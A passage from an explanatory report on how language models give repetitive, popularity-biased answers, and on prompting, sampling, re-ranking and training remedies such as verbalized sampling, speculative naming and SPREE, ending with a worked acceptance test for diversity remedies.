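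Parikh cites research in which repeated retraining on model output removed rare items first. Those experiments were controlled, whereas the open web keeps gaining human text. Developers already train models, including OLMo, on chatbots' replies, but this doesn't show that the practice has narrowed what later models write. Wright and colleagues found that diversity rose, which suggests that any narrowing was too weak to outweigh other changes in the models they tested.

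Retrieval could create a faster loop, because model-written pages can enter search results without retraining. Wright and colleagues warn that this could erase the variety that retrieval adds. Repeated use alone can also narrow output. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems repeatedly described and regenerated their own images until they converged on bland stock scenes, though the article acknowledges that most people don't use AI this way.

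### Reasons to expect less convergence

People don't simply accept what a model suggests. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who saw seven ideas per round submitted just over five on average, and their ideas were less original than the ones on the screen. Editing seems to make results less generic. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 758 consultants in which those who delegated more to AI and edited less got more generic results. But the consultants chose how much to edit, so other differences between them may explain part of this.

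A model can also introduce people to things they didn't know. The users in Iannelli and Ai's study had shown no recent interest in the recommended brands, so some may have discovered a new option. Whether this makes the population more varied depends on whether different people discover different brands.

Convergence can also be useful. *AI and jobs* describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI analysis tools improved their play but led them towards similar openings. Some of that convergence may come from players choosing better moves. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that standardised knowledge is easier to combine across fields, but only if people engage with it actively.

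People's choices were already alike before chatbots. A bestseller list shows every reader the same titles, and a search engine sends many people to the same few pages. A chatbot that replaces a bestseller list could make readers' choices less alike if it recommends less popular books or gives different people different ones. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to choose a book with a chatbot, a search engine, a bestseller list or no help, and calculate how often two people in each group pick the same one. Repeating the task a month later without any tools would show whether any difference lasts.

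## Widening the answers and checking that it worked

Anyone can reword a request, but only a product's builders can choose the candidates or draw the answer at random, and only a model's developer can change its training. Most remedies reduce repetition, but fewer make the answers less famous, and some replace real items with invented ones.

### What users can ask for

The simplest remedy is to ask for a long list, because models can produce many items that they rarely give as a single answer. The reader then has to look past the first few names and check the unfamiliar ones, since a model that runs out of real examples may generate fake ones.

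Stating criteria also helps. A request for "a composer" tends to produce Mozart, while a request for a French composer who wrote symphonies in the 1840s could produce Louise Farrenc. Excluding famous names works well for one person who already knows them and wants to discover something, but less well across many users, because people who exclude the same names may all get the same replacement. GPT-4o showed this pattern with random numbers, where 37 replaced 42.

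Asking for something unusual has the same limit. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different ones, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The chance that two answers match fell from about 61% with a plain request for a fruit to 32%, but most users would still get one of these two fruits, both well-known examples of an unusual fruit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of elaborating a request for a metaphor, collecting 50 replies from each of 15 models for every wording and each of 12 topics. One wording just added the word "creative". The others told the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the replies' embeddings more varied. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea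 fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, calculated from entropy, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could be due to chance.

Even the fall to 35% is uncertain, because the share of replies that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. If many of those replies used the common idea, the true fall was smaller. The researchers didn't measure quality, so some of the new metaphors may make little sense. Still, the results weaken the case that Jiang and colleagues made for changes in training. They had tried one sampling method, min-p, and found that most of the similarity remained, but a simple change of wording reduced similarity on the same kind of measure.

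Changes in wording complicate testing, but they can also widen the answers. Different wordings can produce different favourites, as "gemstone" and "precious stone" do, so mixing them can produce more varied answers. Jang and colleagues gave four small open models five open-ended survey tasks, with 200 calls per condition. Paraphrasing the question from call to call raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only surface features such as spacing and punctuation raised the entropy by 0.01 nats, which increases the effective number by about 1%.

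The added variety seems to be more than noise. Jang and colleagues varied the wording of multiple-choice survey questions, the order of the options and the position of the respondent's description. GPT-4o's average error against real US responses fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved closer to the distribution each model gave when asked for one. A paraphrase helps little when the question is asked only once, but a person asking five times can change the wording each time, and a builder can rotate wordings across users.

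*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the language in which a model reasons before it answers. Over up to 200 runs with Qwen3-8B, the variety of answers levelled off much more slowly when each run used a random language from about 100 than when every run used the same language.

### What replaces a banned favourite

Fiction provides the best evidence on what happens when a model can't use its favourites. Models overuse a few character names, such as Elara and Elias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared eight strategies, including an untreated baseline, across 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured how often two characters in a model's stories share a name. They then separated matches on old favourites (names that each made up at least 2% of the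 model's named characters at the start) from matches on all other names.

| Method | Pairs that share an old favourite | Pairs that share another name | Characters with a real first name, English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Reviewer that sends repeated names back | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

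The ban nearly eliminated the names the models had overused, but they began repeating new ones. Gemma 3 used *Hemlock* 44 times. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters before, called 78 of them *Zorvath*. Matches of both kinds together still fell from 7.3% to 1.6% in the table, which supports a milder conclusion than that of Mozo Quesada and colleagues, who write that such bans displace repetition instead of removing it. The bigger drawback was that the models used more invented names. The share of first names that appear in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

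A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase could be due to chance.

The researchers devised a method called speculative naming. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program counts the names in earlier stories. The strict version rejects any set containing a name whose share has reached 2%, either at the start or in the current run, and takes the most probable set that remains. If none remains, it takes the set with the least-used names. If the model starts to favour a new name, that name soon reaches the limit too. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story the ordinary way.

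Speculative naming's advantage over the reviewer depends on whether surnames count. The table treats *Kaelen Voss* and *Kaelen Thorne* as different names, and about 40% of the names from speculative naming had more than one part, compared with 3% to 5% at the start. Counting first names only, 1.0% of pairs matched with speculative naming and 1.1% with the reviewer. Speculative naming still reduced matches by at least 86%, because ignoring surnames can only raise the original 7.3%.

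It is less clear whether readers benefit. Three people, including the paper's first author, judged pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names from speculative naming more natural than the original ones in 6 of the 8 comparisons that had a winner, which could easily be due to chance.

### Verbalized sampling

The request for names with probabilities comes from verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It needs no retraining and has three steps:

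1. Ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee.
2. Divide each probability by the total, so that they add up to one.
3. Draw one answer according to those probabilities.

Suppose a model lists oak at 0.50, maple at 0.30, pine at 0.20, birch at 0.15 and hornbeam at 0.10. These add up to 1.25, so after the second step oak has 40%, maple 24%, pine 16%, birch 12% and hornbeam 8%. The user then gets oak less than half the time instead of nearly always. The second step is often necessary. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which several candidates' probabilities often added up to more than one. The third step should use a program or dice, since a model that favours 42 when asked for a random number can't reliably make the draw itself.

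In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. In the airport test, single requests produced only Chicago's two airports, but Huang and colleagues report that the probabilities from one call had an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally common destinations at a temperature of 0.2 and 19 at a temperature of 1.

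Later tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared a plain request for all valid answers with one that also asked for probabilities. With up to a hundred answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers after the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 94%. This test measures how many valid answers a list covers, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities improve sampling from the list. Jang and colleagues came closer to testing that, and found that a list of examples matched the target distribution as well as stated probabilities did.

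Verbalized sampling is better at reducing repetition than at reducing popularity bias. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities for US states roughly matched how often the states appear in training text, so drawing from them would restore variety but keep the text's bias towards California and Texas. A builder who wants lesser-known items to appear more often can instead draw evenly from the valid answers on the list. In the tree example, this would raise hornbeam's probability from 8% to 20%.

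### What builders can change

Espín-Noboa and Méndez used LLMScholarBench, a benchmark for recommendations of scholars, to test three common changes. They asked 22 models for physicists and compared the names with the American Physical Society's records. For the main data, they repeated each request twice a day for 31 days.

| Change | Accuracy and reliability | Diversity of the physicists |
|---|---|---|
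| Higher temperature | Fewer usable lists and less consistent names | Hardly changed |
| Request for a gender-balanced list | More refusals and fewer names that matched a real physicist | Increased |
| Web search, two Gemini models only | Accuracy unchanged or slightly better, but usually fewer usable lists | Decreased |

Raising the temperature changed the names from run to run, but the new names belonged to much the same kinds of people. Jang and colleagues also found that raising the temperature helped only a little. On survey questions, a temperature of 1.5 raised entropy by 0.07 nats, while varying the prompt's wording and layout raised it by 0.42.

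Asking for a balanced list changed who appeared but made the answers less accurate. Accuracy fell most when the request was for women only and stayed high when it was for men only. Models may be able to name fewer female physicists reliably, although not every unmatched name is invented.

Whether a balanced list counts as an improvement depends on the measure. Espín-Noboa and Méndez measure diversity by how evenly a list divides between groups, and parity by how closely it matches the pool. Suppose women make up 15% of a pool. An all-male list has a diversity of 0 and a parity of 0.85, while a balanced list has a diversity of 1 and a parity of 0.65. A builder should decide whether the goal is diversity or parity before changing the prompt.

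Web search has the opposite trade-off to the balanced request, and combining the two increased diversity less than the balanced request alone. Retrieval from a builder's own catalogue offers more control, because the builder can ensure that every item is real and the program can choose candidates by how well they fit the request, without considering popularity. The shortlist still needs testing, because the model can't recommend items that the search step leaves out.

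Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that common prompt formats may also suppress variety. A developer whose software requests JSON can test whether asking for plain text and extracting the items in a separate step gives more varied answers.

### Re-ranking and steering towards a user's taste

If a product scores its candidates, the builder can lower the scores of popular ones. One method covered in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* divides each score by 1 + α*r*, where *r* is the item's popularity as a fraction of the most popular item's and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the most popular song has a score of 10 and an obscure one has 9. With α at 0.5, the popular song falls to 6.7, while the obscure one stays close to 9 and moves ahead. The formula needs positive scores, because dividing a negative score would raise it.

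Lowering popularity for everyone can make recommendations fit people's tastes less well. The paper tested such methods on one dataset of places, one of beers and two of films. For beers and films, the ordinary recommender already tended to suggest items less popular than the users' past choices, so lowering popularity further increased the mismatch.

The paper's own method, SPREE, adjusts recommendations separately for each user. To build it, the researchers gave the recommender artificial histories that contained only popular items or only obscure ones. They recorded its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, averaged them for each type of history, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations shifts recommendations towards obscure items, and subtracting it shifts them towards popular ones.

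The size and direction of the shift depend on the user. SPREE estimates what share of the user's past items are less popular than the median recommendation, then subtracts 0.5. If 80% of a listener's past songs are less popular, the result is 0.3 and the system shifts towards obscure songs, whereas a share of 30% gives −0.2 and a shift towards popular ones. In the experiments, SPREE gave the best trade-off between accuracy and matching users' taste for popular items.

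SPREE needs access to the model's activations and the user's history, and the paper tested it on conventional recommenders, not chatbots. For a one-off request, a builder could instead let the user choose between well-known and less familiar suggestions.

### What developers can train

Developers can make variety the default, so users don't need special prompts. One way is to train a model on the answers of many people, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey responses. They judge the result by the collision ratio, which is how often two of the model's answers match, divided by how often two people's answers do. It took about 3,000 training examples to bring the median ratio within 10% of 1, the human level, for every model and survey. Smaller training sets sometimes made the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it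 recovered.

Models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems, measuring structural similarity instead of exact matches. Before training, two Gemma models' programs were more alike than people's, and two Qwen models' programs were less alike. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of 1. Maximising variety would have moved the Qwen models further from that level.

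If a model copies people's answers imperfectly, two of its answers can match more or less often than two people's do. If people give an answer with probability *p* and the model gives it with probability *p* + *b*, the model's chance of a match exceeds people's by Σ*b*² + 2Σ*pb*. The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and large enough to outweigh it. Suppose people split 60–40 between oak and maple, so their answers match 52% of the time. A model that splits 80–20 has a match rate of 68%, while one that splits 50–50 has a match rate of 50%.

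A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the model gives the same answers as people. Two answers from a model that split 60–40 between hornbeam and pine would also match 52% of the time.

Reinforcement learning poses another problem because it usually scores each answer separately. If oak scores even slightly higher than every other tree, always answering oak earns the highest reward. Jang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, scoring groups of answers, so that ten different valid trees could score higher than ten oaks.

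Two recent methods let developers control the variety of a model's answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers that stand for different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that its variety can be adjusted on request, and reports that this preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. That result doesn't show whether a model would name less famous composers.

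Training a model to avoid specific words has the same weakness as banning them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 whose developers had trained it to avoid overused names and phrases. It used those names less, but other names became common instead. When the researchers also banned its 20 most common names, *Fitzwilliam* became the most common.

### An acceptance test

To find out whether a remedy worked, the tester should ask the same questions before and after applying it, with the same model version, number of runs and other settings. The tester should choose the measures and the smallest worthwhile improvement before anyone sees the results, and can then calculate the change for each question and resample whole questions to get a margin of error.

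Some categories should be held out until the remedy is final, then used to test whether it works more generally. A prompt adjusted until it works for trees and composers may have no effect on answers about rivers or painters.

Next, the tester should check that each new item exists and suits the request. A database can confirm that a composer is real, but people need to judge relevance, ideally without knowing which answers came from the new version. The tester should also report refusals and unusable replies, since several remedies tested in LLMScholarBench increased them.

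An invented example shows why these checks have to come before the diversity scores. A builder asks a model for a nineteenth-century composer 100 times and gets Chopin 60 times, Brahms 20, and Liszt and Schumann 10 each. After a change to the prompt, the model gives Chopin 48 times, Brahms 16, Liszt and Schumann 8 each, and 20 different made-up names once each. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of page views is 5.5 for Chopin and 5.0 for each of the other three real composers, with a floor of 3.0 for names without a Wikipedia article.

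| Measure | Before | After, all answers | After, real composers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Modal share | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Effective number (entropy) | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Mean log₁₀ page views | 5.30 | 4.84 | 5.30 |

After the remedy, the real composers appear in exactly the same proportions relative to one another as before, but one user in five now gets a composer who doesn't exist. Without a validity check, these invented composers make it look as if the variety has more than doubled and the answers have become much less famous. The share of invalid answers therefore has to appear next to the diversity scores, because removing those answers from the calculation would hide the harm.

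The tester should report both concentration and popularity, since either can improve without the other. If Farrenc replaced Chopin in all 60 of the original answers, the answers would become less famous, but the effective number would still be 3.0. A test that counted only matches on the four original composers would show a fall from 41% of pairs to 6%, an apparent reduction of 86%. But matches on Farrenc would rise from zero to 36%, so the total would still be 41%, and users would get the same answer as one another just as often as before.
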